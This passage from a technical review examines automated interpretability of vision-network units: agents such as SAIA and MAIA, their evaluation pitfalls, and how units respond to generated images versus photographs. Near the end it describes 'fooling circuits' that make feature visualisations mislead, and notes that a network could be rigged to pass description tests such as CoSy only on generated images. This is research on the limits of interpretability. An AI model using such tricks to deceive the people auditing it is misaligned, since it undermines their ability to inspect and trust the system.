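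A description that gives only one side of an "or" can pass the same test. For example, if the correct description is "benches that are wooden or on a beach", an agent could test only "wooden benches". Wooden benches would all score high and metal benches in parks and streets would score low, so the two groups would separate and the run would end. Only a metal bench on a beach would reveal the other attribute. Li and colleagues suggest that runs end too early for this reason, and propose experiments that branch to look for further attributes. In the actual run on this case, SAIA settled on traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings, probably because such benches are often wooden.

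### Faulty tools and biased generators

Li and colleagues also deliberately disrupted SAIA's image generator by replacing the prompt with an empty one in half of the calls, so the resulting images were unrelated to the experiment. SAIA detected the problem in 80% of these trials and ignored the images or changed its method, for instance by editing a top-scoring photograph.

The 80% figure probably overstates how often the agent would notice ordinary mistakes, because an empty prompt produces an obvious error. The failures in earlier sections are subtler, such as a bow tie of the wrong colour or a parked car that disappears during an edit.

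The second experiment used a tie detector that responds more strongly when a man wears the tie. Li and colleagues changed "a person" in SAIA's prompts to "a man" in 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of cases, and to "a woman" in the rest. SAIA found the dependence on men at every setting, but it needed more rounds when most of the pictures showed men. If every picture shows a man, comparing the pictures' scores can't reveal this dependence. The unmodified generator had nearly the same problem, since it almost always drew a man when the prompt asked for a person wearing a tie.

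SAIA also studied two existing models, CLIP and the object detector YOLOv8. It concluded, for example, that CLIP associates teachers with classrooms and that YOLOv8 detects pedestrians more confidently at crossings. Li and colleagues checked SAIA's conclusions on photographs. Each table cell gives the average score with the attribute and then without it.

| Model and concept | Generated images | Photographs |
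|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| CLIP, wine glass | 0.27 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.20 |
| YOLOv8, biker | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

All five effects have the same direction in photographs, but their sizes differ. The gap for wine glasses shrinks from 0.06 to 0.01, while the gap for pedestrians doubles from 0.21 to 0.42. Photographs without a crossing may also show pedestrians who are smaller or partly hidden, so the crossing isn't necessarily the cause of the larger gap.

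### Grading an agent against published answers

Another way to evaluate an agent is to check whether it reaches the same conclusions as human researchers. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* and found several problems. They studied circuits in language models, not vision models. A circuit is a group of components that together perform a task, such as working out who receives the drink in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

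An agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 investigated the components of six published circuits. It averaged 14.2 tool calls and 4.5 rounds of experiments per component. In a simpler baseline, the same language model received a fixed set of results and wrote an explanation in one pass. GPT-5 compared the explanations with the published ones, and the agent did no better overall than the baseline.

That comparison is hard to interpret because Claude could give some of the answers without running any experiments. When asked about the circuit for the drink task, it listed the components and their functions. This was easy to miss during the evaluation because its output never mentioned recognising the task, usually used different terms from the original paper, and still contained mistakes. For another circuit, Claude could guess a plausible mechanism from the task alone.

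Haklay and colleagues then mixed the experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Performance on the drink task changed little until shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, then fell sharply, so the agent and the baseline were using the evidence to some extent. Moderate noise may have had little effect because they remembered the answer or because they could still detect the pattern.

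The published answers can also be wrong or incomplete. Earlier researchers described one component as attending to the previous word, but on 150 new passages it gave that word the most attention only 42% of the time. Grading only the final explanation also ignores how the agent reached it, so an agent that tests its hypothesis on new sentences gets the same grade as one that guesses correctly.

Similar problems could affect vision agents. A language model may have memorized published descriptions of well-known units, such as the curve detectors in Inception V1. Simulated units avoid this problem, but an agent could still guess some of their labels from common associations. Among MAIA's simulated units, an agent could guess "leash" after seeing dogs, or "tie" after seeing suits, whereas "firework or whisker" and "stairs or fruit" are hard to guess. Li and colleagues included models with unusual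 associations, such as an apron detector that responds more strongly to men. SAIA scored lower on these, perhaps because its language model was biased toward the usual association, though its scores still improved over the rounds.

Haklay and colleagues' noise test would also work for vision units. A researcher could shuffle the activations among the images before returning them to the agent. If the agent still produces the correct label, it must be getting the answer from something other than the measurements.

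### Costs and simpler alternatives

A ten-round SAIA run cost about $3 in 2025, and each round took 10 to 20 minutes on one graphics processor. At that rate, a typical run of three rounds would cost about $0.90 and take 45 minutes. Describing all 2,048 channels in the last stage of ResNet-50 would cost about $1,800 and take 64 days on one processor, while CLIP-Dissect takes only minutes. Agents therefore make most sense for a small number of important units, or for cases where faster methods disagree.

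Open models could lower the cost. In 2024, Rott Shaham and colleagues tried several in place of GPT-4V and found them much worse, although early experiments with fine-tuning were promising. Open models have improved a lot since then, so that result is weak evidence about current ones.

Some newer systems, such as SIEVE, use a language model but don't let it plan the experiments. *Letting the neural code speak* also uses a fixed procedure. It starts with captions because multimodal models have difficulty comparing many pictures at once, and its instructions also cover the size, position and colour of the features and properties that can change without affecting the response. A fixed procedure makes tests easier to repeat and to compare across units, but an agent can react to a surprising result, such as a dog that excites a supposed necktie unit.

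### Safeguards for an agent's conclusions

An agent's label would be easier to trust if the final test were separate from the search. Once the agent has settled on a label, a program should test it on new images, as after any other search, using prompts the agent hasn't seen. If the agent sees the results and revises its label, those images become part of the search, and the new label needs another set. Reporting the number of attempts also helps readers judge how much selection took place.

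Another precaution is to record predictions before measuring. In the bow-tie run, the necktie's activation of 4.1 could be evidence for or against "something worn at the neck". If the agent had first predicted an activation above 5, the result would clearly count against that description. SAIA's self-evaluation already assigns each image to the high or low group in advance, but neither agent has to make such predictions during its ordinary experiments. The program that runs the experiments should store the predictions so the language model can't change them later.

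A separate judge can check both the images and the label. When it checks an image, it should not be given the activation or the hypothesis. MAIA's second copy of GPT-4V nearly meets this condition, but it is likely to make the same visual mistakes as the first, so a different model is a better choice. When the judge checks the label, it should be given the images and activations from the final test, but not the agent's reasons for choosing that label.

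These precautions would still miss one of the two concepts an "or" unit responds to if none of the new images contained it. A second agent could look for images that activate the unit but don't fit the label. For the bench detector, it could keep the bench metal and vary everything else. Wood in the bench could not then explain a high score on a beach.

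## Comparing unit responses to photographs and generated images

Most of the tests so far assume that a unit responds to a generated image of a bow tie much as it does to a photograph of one. Two studies have measured the difference directly. In one, output units in object classifiers responded slightly more to generated images than to photographs, while in the other, hidden units in a scene classifier responded less.

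### Output units in object classifiers

Kopf and colleagues compared output units' activations on CoSy's generated close-ups with their activations on photographs of the same class. They tested 50 random classes in each of the four ImageNet classifiers from their check with known labels. In all four models, the median activation was slightly higher on the generated images. For the "coffee mug" unit of ResNet18, the two sets of activations overlapped strongly.

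Kopf and colleagues consider the difference small because zero lies within one standard deviation of it. But that standard deviation describes how much the difference varies from class to class. With 50 classes, the standard error of the average is about a seventh as large, so generated images could have a reliable advantage on average even if many classes show none.

Their check with random labels also measures how generated images affect a unit when the concept is irrelevant. When the controls excluded the unit's own class, generated pictures of randomly chosen classes had average AUCs of 0.49 to 0.52 and mean activation differences of −0.01 to 0.13 standard deviations, with standard errors of 0.11 to 0.16. A large average shift is therefore unlikely in these output units, although individual units may shift in either direction.

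### Hidden units in a scene classifier

Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman (2026), in *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?*, trained an InceptionV3 network on SUN2012, a collection of scene photographs with labelled objects. They studied the 64 units of its last hidden layer and made two counterparts for each of 793 photographs:

- For the text-guided image, Stable Diffusion XL drew a picture from a prompt that named the scene and listed the labelled objects.
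- For the structure-guided image, Stable Diffusion 1.5 started from the photograph itself and partly redrew it, using a similar prompt. The settings kept most of the layout.

They counted a unit as active if its activation was at least 80% of the highest value it reached on any photograph. They also had "confirmed" descriptions for 25 units, meaning that at least 80% of web photographs of the described concept activated the unit. They tested four hypotheses:

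1. A photograph activates more units than its generated counterpart.
2. Relevant units have lower activations on the generated image. In one analysis, a confirmed unit is relevant if its description matches an object in the photograph. In another, it is relevant if the photograph activates it.
3. Of the units that the photograph activates, the generated image activates fewer.
4. The photograph activates more confirmed units.

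Their effect size is the rank-biserial correlation. For each pair, the program subtracts the generated image's value from the photograph's, drops any zeros, and ranks the differences by size without regard to sign. If $R_+$ is the sum of the ranks of the positive differences and $R_-$ the sum for the negative ones, the effect size is

$$r = \frac{R_+ - R_-}{R_+ + R_-}$$

Differences of 3, 2 and −1, for example, have ranks 3, 2 and 1, so $r = (5-1)/6 \approx 0.67$. An $r$ of 1 means the photograph always had the higher value, and 0 means no tendency either way.

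Sen Sarma and colleagues also compared each photograph with a JPEG-compressed copy and two blurred copies to find out whether poor image quality could explain the results. The last column of the table gives the number of units whose average activation was lower than on the photographs.

| Compared with the photograph | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2, by description | Hypothesis 2, by activation | Hypothesis 3 | Hypothesis 4 | Weaker units |
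|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-guided image | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 42 of 64 |
| Structure-guided image | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 53 of 64 |
| JPEG copy | −0.16 | −0.07 | 0.50 | 1.00 | −0.09 | 12 of 64 |
| Mildly blurred copy | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 22 of 64 |
| More strongly blurred copy | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 37 of 64 |

The results with generated images were statistically significant for every hypothesis, but some of the effects were modest. For Hypothesis 1, about half of the text-guided pairs showed no difference in the number of active units. The photograph activated more units in 60% of the remaining pairs.

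JPEG compression and mild blur did not reproduce the full pattern, but the stronger blur supported all four hypotheses. Sen Sarma and colleagues argue that generation has a stronger effect than this blur because its p-values are smaller. However, p-values also depend on the number of pairs. For Hypothesis 1, the effect sizes were about the same: 0.21 for the stronger blur, with 302 usable pairs, and 0.20 for text-guided generation, with 402. Blur is a less convincing explanation for Hypothesis 2 by description, where text-guided generation had twice the effect of the stronger blur.

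The number of weaker units is also hard to interpret, because the 64 units are not independent pieces of evidence. Compression left only 12 weaker, so a change that viewers would barely notice can push most units in the same direction. Comparing the 42 weaker units with the 32 expected if each unit were equally likely to rise or fall therefore makes the evidence look clearer than it is.

### The missing second photograph

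Hypothesis 3 could not have failed, because its test counts only the units that the photograph activated. The generated image can never activate more of these units than the photograph did. The photograph therefore has the higher count in every pair that differs, and $r$ is always 1.00, even for JPEG copies.

The share of units that stay active is more informative. Each photograph activated 0.80 units on average. Of these units, 7% were also active on the text-guided image, 20% on the structure-guided image and 60% on the JPEG copy. Even the 7% figure doesn't show that generation suppresses units, because a new photograph of the same kind of scene might activate no more of them.

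Suppose a unit's activations on photographs follow a bell curve, and the activations for two photographs with the same scene type and objects have a correlation of 0.5. If one photograph is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, the other will average only 1.25 above it, and will match or exceed the first about 7% of the time. The correlation is invented, but with a correlation like this, activations could fall as much as they did for text-guided images even if generation itself had no effect.

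The same problem affects Hypothesis 2 when relevance depends on activation, which explains why those effect sizes are so close to 1. The missing control is a second photograph of the same scene type, preferably with the same objects. If 7% of the active units also stay active on that photograph, the text-guided images have not suppressed them, but if 30% do, something about the generated images is reducing the number that stay active.

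The other comparisons largely avoid this selection effect. The description-based test of Hypothesis 2 selects units by what the photograph shows, and the count of weaker units includes all 64. The tests of Hypotheses 1 and 4 are only slightly biased, because each unit's threshold comes from the photographs, so at least one photograph must activate the unit.

In these comparisons, the generator may have left out some of the listed objects, so a unit labelled "bathtub" may respond weakly only because the picture has no bathtub. The text-guided prompt also described every scene as an "interior", although some units had descriptions such as "snowy mountain" and "skyscraper", so some prompts may have asked for the inside of an outdoor scene. Checking each picture for the listed objects, and comparing only those that contain the relevant one, would distinguish missing content from a weaker response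 to the same content.

On SUN2012, structure-guided images had the larger effects, even though they should lose fewer objects. Sen Sarma and colleagues note that Stable Diffusion 1.5 sometimes distorted the scene, especially when the photograph was low-resolution.

### Repeats with another network and generator

Sen Sarma and colleagues repeated the experiment with a ResNet50V2 network and 1,370 photographs from ADE20K, another collection of annotated scenes. They generated images with both Stable Diffusion and the newer FLUX.1.

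| Generated image | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2, by description | Hypothesis 4 | Weaker units | Weaker confirmed units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, text-guided | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 38 of 64 | 17 of 20 |
| Stable Diffusion, structure-guided | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 37 of 64 | 15 of 20 |
| FLUX.1, text-guided | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 34 of 64 | 15 of 20 |
| FLUX.1, structure-guided | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 31 of 64 | 14 of 20 |

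The results for all four hypotheses were again significant, but this time the structure-guided images had smaller effects than the text-guided ones instead of larger, perhaps because they kept the objects and were less distorted. If so, much of the text-guided effect comes from differences in content, and generation itself has about as large an effect as the stronger blur on SUN2012.

About half of all units responded more weakly to FLUX.1 images than to photographs, so there is little sign of general suppression. The confirmed units responded more weakly more often. They respond to nameable things such as toilets and cars, which an image generator can omit or draw badly. But there are only 20 confirmed units, and their results come from the same images, so the difference may be partly chance.

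### How both findings can hold

An output unit's activation can rise even when the activations of most hidden units feeding it fall. The output is a weighted sum, so a drop in a hidden unit with a negative weight raises it. Suppose a "kitchen" output equals the activation of a stove unit minus that of a clutter unit. On a photograph, these activations are 4.0 and 2.0, so the output is 2.0. On a generated image of a tidier kitchen, they fall to 3.6 and 1.0, but the output rises to 2.6.

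The generated images also differed between the two studies. Kopf and colleagues generated close-ups of a single object, while ImageNet photographs often show the object small, partly hidden or among other things. A generated image may therefore excite the mug unit more than a photograph does because it shows the mug more clearly. Sen Sarma and colleagues asked for whole scenes with long lists of objects, and a generator is more likely to leave out an object or draw it too small in such scenes.

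Hidden units can respond strongly to generated images. In SIEVE, the descriptions that survived filtering came from hidden units and had a mean activation rate of about 86%. To separate the effect of unit type from that of framing, a researcher could record hidden and output units in the same network on photographs and generated images of both close-ups and full scenes.

### Traces of generation in image encoders

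Research on detecting generated images provides further evidence that vision models process them differently from photographs. The usual method is to train a linear probe, a weighted sum of an encoder's outputs with weights chosen to separate two classes, while leaving the encoder unchanged.

In *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2026), Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva trained probes on ImageNet photographs and Stable Diffusion 1.4 images, then tested them on images from ten generators. With generated images as the positives, the average AUC was 0.85 for OpenCLIP, 0.97 for MetaCLIP 2, 0.94 for a large version of DINOv3 and 0.99 for a very large version.

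Differences in content do not explain this result. Cozzolino and colleagues made nearly identical copies of 1,000 photographs by running the diffusion process part of the way towards noise and back. The detector often classified the copies as generated, even when the process had gone only a short way. The researchers then swapped coarse and fine detail between the photographs and the copies. The coarse detail affected the decision most, and restoring only the very coarsest part of the photograph changed the decision from generated to real. Shrinking an image removes mainly fine detail, so resizing pictures to a network's input size won't remove this coarse trace.

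Generated images can separate from other images even without a trained detector. *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (Asperti, 2026) found that paintings by people and by generators largely separate along the directions in which CLIP's representations vary most. The separation persisted after greyscale conversion, cropping and heavy shrinking. However, the two sets of paintings were not matched, so differences in subject and style may contribute. *Detecting AI-Generated Images via Distributional Deviations from Real Images* (2026) similarly found, on a broader benchmark, that photographs cluster in CLIP's representation and most generated images lie outside the cluster.

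The strength of the trace depends on the encoder. *Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) measured how much photographs and generated images overlap along the direction that best separates them. The overlap was 1.1% for Perception Encoder, a model trained on images and text, and 9.0% for DINOv3.

Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *Simplicity Prevails*, suggest that newer encoders have learned to distinguish generated images from photographs because their training data includes generated images. On four collections of images from the web, a probe on DINOv3 was right 94.0% of the time, compared with 63.6% for the older DINOv2. They did not retrain an encoder without generated images, so the evidence for this explanation is indirect. If it is correct, some units in recent encoders may respond to generated images regardless of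 what the images show. Almost any description of such a unit would then do well in a test that compares images generated from the description with photographs.

The layer matters too. Most current generators finish by decoding a compressed image, which leaves a trace. Passing an image through the generator's autoencoder (its encoder and decoder) changes a generated picture less than a photograph, because the generated picture has already been through the decoder once. *Déjà VAE: When Do Autoencoder Traces Reveal Generated Images?* (Pandey, 2026) uses the size of this change in a vision encoder's representation to tell the two apart. The AUC was 0.78 in a middle layer of DINOv3 and 0.52 in the final layer. For CLIP the values were 0.85 and 0.59, though with its middle layers the method misclassified some blurred photographs as generated. Units in middle layers may therefore be more sensitive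 to this trace than the final-layer units that researchers usually describe.

A detector can combine tiny differences across many units, so none of these results shows that a particular unit is biased. If generation shifts each of $n$ independent units by $\delta$ standard deviations, the best weighted sum shifts by $\delta\sqrt{n}$. The large DINOv3 model outputs 1,024 numbers, and its AUC of 0.94 corresponds to a combined shift of about 2.2 standard deviations, which an average shift of 0.07 per unit would be enough to produce. For a single unit, a shift of 0.07 would raise the AUC of an irrelevant description from 0.50 to only 0.52. Real units are correlated and the shift is probably uneven, so some units may have much larger shifts.

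### What a shift does to the AUC

A shift matters when a test compares generated positive images with photographic controls. Suppose activations on the controls follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and activations on the positive images follow the same distribution moved up by $d$. The difference between a random positive and a random control then has a mean of $d$ and a variance of 2, so

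$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

An irrelevant description has $d = 0$ and an AUC of 0.50, but if generation alone adds half a standard deviation, its AUC rises to 0.64. A correct description with $d = 1$ has an AUC of 0.76, which also falls to 0.64 if generation subtracts half a standard deviation. An AUC of 0.64 could therefore come from either description, and using more images would make the estimate more precise without distinguishing between them.

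The strongest descriptions are less affected when scored by AUC. At $d = 3$, subtracting half a standard deviation lowers the AUC only from 0.98 to 0.96. The same subtraction would lower the activation rate from 75% to 57%, with the threshold set at the top 1% of photographs. Two papers that use different scores could therefore reach different conclusions about whether using generated images matters.

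The formula also assumes that activations on both sets are equally spread out. Cozzolino and colleagues found that regenerated images varied less than the original photographs in the generator's compressed representation, and prompts for a single concept reduce variety further. If the activations on generated images have a standard deviation of $s$, the formula becomes

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}\right)$$

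Reduced variety can make a description look better on one score and worse on another. With $d = 1$, lowering $s$ to 0.5 raises the AUC from 0.76 to 0.81, although the average response is the same. The activation rate falls from about 9% to 0.4% because fewer responses are extreme enough to pass the threshold.

### Using generated controls

The simplest correction is to generate the control images too. A researcher can caption a random sample of the control photographs and generate images from the captions, using the same generator, settings and image size as for the positive images. As in SemanticLens, a shift common to all generated images then largely cancels out, so an irrelevant description returns to an AUC of about 0.50. The AUC depends only on the order of the activations, so it also stays the same if generation compresses or stretches them all in the same way.

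Using generated controls doesn't correct for a shift that affects only the positive images. Suppose a unit responds to fine fur and has an average activation of 3.0 on photographs of dogs and 1.0 on other photographs. If the generator draws fur too smoothly, the unit's average might fall to 2.2 on generated dogs but stay at 1.0 on generated kitchens and boats. The gap between generated dogs and controls would then be 1.2 instead of 2.0, whether the controls are photographs or generated images. Comparing the two sets of controls wouldn't reveal the problem, because the unit averages 1.0 on both.

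Photographic controls are still useful for measuring how strongly the unit responds to ordinary images. A researcher can estimate the general effect of generation by subtracting the unit's average response to the photographic controls from its average response to the generated ones. The two sets need similar content, or the difference will also reflect what the images show.

Differences in compression and resizing can by themselves shift a unit's responses. GenImage, a benchmark for detectors of generated images, stores its photographs as JPEG files and its generated images in a lossless format, so Pandey saved both as JPEG before comparing them. On another benchmark, Pandey's detector scored 4.4 percentage points above a rival when the photographs were shrunk to the size of the generated images, but 9.7 points below it when they were cropped instead. Both sets should therefore go through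 the same compression and resizing, as with edited photographs.

An easier partial control is to pass the control photographs through the generator's autoencoder. Both sets then carry the decoder's trace, and the photographs keep their content. This works only with the right decoder. Pandey found that two nearly identical versions of Stable Diffusion XL's autoencoder identified 7% and 100% of the same generated images. The control also leaves out the coarser changes from the diffusion process, which seem to matter more for final-layer features. Cozzolino and colleagues' detector correctly classified 97.9% of photographs as real, and still classified 95.5% as real after they were passed through an autoencoder.

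### A test on satellite images

The gap between generated images and photographs should be wider when a network's training images are unlike the generator's. Ji and colleagues tested this with a ResNet18 trained on EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images. The table compares its mean activation rates with those of a ResNet18 trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs. WWW is another method that uses CLIP to describe units.

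| Method | Satellite images | Scene photographs |
|---|---|---|
| SIEVE | 75.45% | 84.40% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 43.16% | 56.90% |
| WWW | 37.43% | 46.79% |

All three methods did worse on satellite images. One plausible reason is that the generated pictures differ clearly from the aerial views in perspective and texture, as examples from Ji and colleagues show. The descriptions may also have been worse, since all three methods use CLIP to match images with words, and CLIP may be less reliable on satellite images. SIEVE's performance fell by a smaller proportion, but this is hard to compare with the other methods' results because SIEVE's filtering can remove correct concepts that the generator draws from the wrong angle.

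The 75.45% activation rate is surprisingly high for pictures that look so unlike the training images. The descriptions may be good enough to work even from an unfamiliar angle. Alternatively, ground-level pictures may push units trained on satellite images to extreme values whatever they show. The activation rate can't distinguish these explanations because its threshold comes only from the original images. Testing generated pictures of unrelated concepts would help distinguish them. If 60% of those also exceeded the threshold, most of the 75.45% would have nothing to do with the descriptions.

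## When results on synthetic images carry over to photographs

Researchers usually want to know how a unit responds to photographs, because most vision models are used on photographs. A description can still be right if the unit responds differently to photographs and generated images. For example, a unit that responds 20% less to every generated image may still respond most to bow ties. The difference matters when it leads researchers to the wrong description or to a badly wrong estimate of how often the unit fires.

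### Three ways a result can fail to carry over

Images of a concept come in several kinds. For bow ties, these might be large black ones on men in suits, small patterned ones in group portraits, and ones on dogs. If kind $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of the images, and the unit fires on a share $f_k$ of that kind, its sufficiency is

$$P(F \mid C) = \sum_k w_k f_k$$

Artifacts left by the generator or editor, such as overly smooth fur or a visible seam, change $f_k$, so the unit fires at a different rate on synthetic images than on comparable photographs.

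When generated images are too typical, they change $w_k$, the share of images that are of kind $k$. Suppose 20% of photographed bow ties are large and face the camera, and a unit fires on 95% of these but only 40% of the others. Its sufficiency on photographs is $0.2 \times 0.95 + 0.8 \times 0.40 = 0.51$. If a generator draws only large, front-facing bow ties, the same unit scores 0.95, even though it responds to each picture as it would to a similar photograph. A researcher can correct for this by generating every kind, measuring the unit's firing rate $f_k$ on each, and weighting these rates by each kind's share of the photographs.

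The third problem is that synthetic images can show things that never appear in photographs, such as a horse with antelope horns. A unit may respond to the horns themselves and not to any flaw in the picture, but its response to such an image doesn't affect its behaviour on photographs. Whether this counts as a failure depends on the question. The response is irrelevant to someone predicting activations on holiday snapshots, but it may be what someone studying the unit's selectivity needs.

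The main reason to use synthetic images is that they can show unusual combinations, such as a bow tie without a shirt collar, even if every photograph in a collection shows both or neither. That collection then can't confirm how a neuron responds to a bow tie alone. A researcher can still compare the neuron's responses to generated images and photographs that show both items or neither. If the responses agree closely, it is more reasonable to trust the result for generated bow ties without collars, although this is still an extrapolation. A combination missing from one collection may also turn up later, as when a classifier trained on huskies in snow receives a picture of a husky indoors.

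### The same dispute in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have long disagreed about whether to study visual neurons with artificial patterns or natural images. In its December 2005 issue, *Nature Neuroscience* published one article for each side.

*In praise of artifice* (Rust and Movshon, 2005) defends artificial stimuli. Its main objection to natural images is that their features are correlated in complex and poorly understood ways. When a neuron fires at a natural image, it may be responding to one feature or to another that usually appears with it. Statistical corrections exist, but they require assumptions about how the neuron works, which is what the experiment was supposed to find out.

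Rust and Movshon also appeal to the history of V1 research. The standard model of the 1980s passed an image through one or two filters and converted the result into a firing rate. Researchers later found that many neurons need more filters, that their sensitivity adjusts to brightness and contrast and depends on what they responded to earlier, and that surrounding patterns can suppress a response. Rust and Movshon say all these discoveries came from artificial stimuli such as bars and gratings, and that nobody has shown a V1 response to natural images that the extended model fails to capture. This is weak support, because they also acknowledge that nobody could yet fit the whole model to a single neuron.

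Felsen and Dan (2005) argue in *A natural approach to studying vision* that natural stimuli are vital for understanding sensory processing. Most ideas about sensory processing came from studies using simple parametric stimuli, and Felsen and Dan doubt that this approach alone can explain how an animal sees in its own environment.

An experiment by the same two researchers and others supports their concern. Felsen, Touryan and colleagues (2005), in *Cortical Sensitivity to Visual Features in Natural Scenes*, recorded neurons in the visual cortex of cats. They estimated the pattern that each neuron preferred, then paired each natural image with a random one that had the same overall contrast and contained the preferred pattern at the same strength. If only the pattern mattered, the two images should have produced equal responses on average. They modelled the response $r$ to a pattern of strength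 $x$ as

$$r = r_0 + \beta x^2$$

where $\beta$ is the neuron's sensitivity. In 14 complex cells, which respond to a pattern whether it is light on dark or dark on light, $\beta$ was markedly higher for natural images. In 14 simple cells, which distinguish the two, there was no significant difference. The effect in complex cells came from the way the waves that make up a natural image line up, as they do at an edge.

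Felsen and colleagues found that neurons' preferred patterns were similar whether estimated from responses to gratings or to natural images. Artificial stimuli had therefore identified what the neurons preferred, but tests on random images underestimated how strongly complex cells respond to those patterns in natural scenes. A vision unit might likewise respond more strongly to a bow tie in a coherent scene than to one pasted onto noise.

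Both sides agree that models should ultimately be tested on natural stimuli. Dan and Rust both contributed to *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?* (Carandini, Demb and colleagues, 2005), a review that sets the goal of predicting responses to arbitrary stimuli, including natural ones. Rust and Movshon want researchers to build models with artificial stimuli and test them on natural ones. They also accept natural images for first explorations of higher brain areas, where little is known about the circuitry. For vision units, this suggests using photographs to find candidate descriptions, synthetic images to distinguish between them, and photographs again for the final check.

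Later results are mixed. *Spatial Adaptation of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cells Between Artificial and Natural Stimuli* (2026) reports that models of retinal cells predict better when researchers fit them separately to random noise and to natural movies. In hearing, *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis* describes a generator whose realistic vocalisations evoked neural responses comparable to those from natural ones. Models fitted to the generated sounds predicted responses equally well. The realism of the stimuli may explain part of this difference, but the studies also examined different senses and kinds of neuron.

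### Networks built to mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a unit's response to synthetic images can be unrelated to its response to photographs. They modified networks so that images optimised to excite a unit would be misleading.

Their first modification, a "fooling circuit", makes a unit respond to feathers in photographs while its optimised image shows a doughnut. It uses an existing feather unit $F$, an existing doughnut unit $D$, and a small added classifier $E$ that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an optimised image. With a large constant $k$, the wiring amounts to

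$$B = \mathrm{ReLU}(D - kE), \qquad C = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(F - k(1-E)\big), \qquad A = B + C$$

For a photograph, the constant pushes $B$ to zero, so the new unit $A$ copies the feather unit. For an image in the middle of an optimisation, it pushes $C$ to zero, so $A$ copies the doughnut unit and the search moves towards images of doughnuts. Geirhos and colleagues applied this method to every output unit of Inception V1 and could make the optimised images show anything they chose, including the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, because the added classifier occasionally misclassified an image.

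The second modification, which needs no classifier, adds a component to each unit that turns on only when activation is higher than any photograph produces. Optimised images usually activate units far more strongly than photographs do, so they turn the component on, and it then steers the optimisation. In one layer of a ResNet-50, all 512 units ended up with nearly identical optimised images, and the network's accuracy did not change.

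With images from a diffusion model, the second trick would probably fail if the images excited the unit no more than photographs do. The first trick could work, since linear probes can already distinguish generated images from photographs with high accuracy. Someone who wanted a network to pass a test like CoSy could in principle add such a probe to it and make the network's units follow their descriptions only on generated images.

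### Ordinary networks and the missing guarantee

Nobody deliberately adds such circuits to an ordinary network, so Geirhos and colleagues also measured how an unmodified Inception V1 processes the two kinds of image. For each class, they compared the activations in every layer for photographs and for the optimised image of that class's output unit. If $\rho$ is the rank correlation between two sets of activations, their normalised similarity is

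$$s = \frac{\rho_{\text{optimised}} - \rho_{\text{different}}}{\rho_{\text{same}} - \rho_{\text{different}}}$$

Here $\rho_{\text{same}}$ and $\rho_{\text{different}}$ are the correlations between photographs of the same class and of different classes. A score of 1 means that the optimised image of a cat resembles cat photographs as much as they resemble one another, and 0 means that it resembles them no more than a photograph of a pizza does. The score was close to 0 through roughly the first two-thirds of the network and rose only in the last third.

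In Borowski and colleagues' experiment, people who had seen only optimised images chose the more activating of two photographs 82% of the time. Geirhos and colleagues' conclusion that optimised images do not explain how networks process natural images is therefore too strong if it means that the images are uninformative. An image can produce the right output through unusual activations in earlier layers and still be informative about that output. Geirhos and colleagues' measurement also covers only one network and one older method of optimisation, so it is weak evidence about pictures from diffusion models. Researchers could easily calculate the same score for those pictures by comparing generated bow ties with photographs of bow ties and of other things.

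Geirhos and colleagues also proved more general theorems. Suppose someone knows which images give a unit its lowest and highest activations, and knows that these activations are 0 and 10. A guess of 5 for any other image is then never wrong by more than 5. They proved that no method can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general, because for every network there is another with the same two extreme images and very different activations elsewhere. No method can even guarantee a correct answer about which extreme a new image's activation will be closer to. Guarantees require strong assumptions, for example that the activation is a straight-line function of a single input.

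These worst-case results prove that optimised images give no guarantee without assumptions about the network, but they don't show that trained units are often as misleading as the modified ones. The theorems also concern two extreme images, whereas a test of a description uses many. But adding more generated images would not create a guarantee, because an unrestricted function could still take any values on photographs.

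A random sample of photographs provides a statistical guarantee, at least for the collection it comes from. If a unit fires on 90 of 100 randomly chosen photographs of bow ties, the 95% confidence interval for the whole collection is about 83% to 94%, regardless of how the network works. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimised images to explore rather than to confirm, and always combining them with images from a dataset. They warn that an adversary can also manipulate which photographs a unit appears to prefer.

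### Confirming a description on retrieved photographs

Studies of concept induction, a method that derives descriptions by logical reasoning, have a standard procedure for confirming them on new images. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, applied it to 64 units of a scene classifier:

1. For each unit, they collected photographs that reached at least 80% of its highest activation and others that reached at most 20%. A reasoning program then searched a hierarchy of about two million Wikipedia concepts for one that separated the two sets.
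2. They used the description as a search term and retrieved up to 200 pictures from Google Images.
3. They confirmed the description if at least 80% of the pictures in one part of this set activated the unit.
4. On the remaining fifth of the pictures, a Mann–Whitney test checked whether the unit's activations ranked higher than on pictures retrieved for other descriptions.

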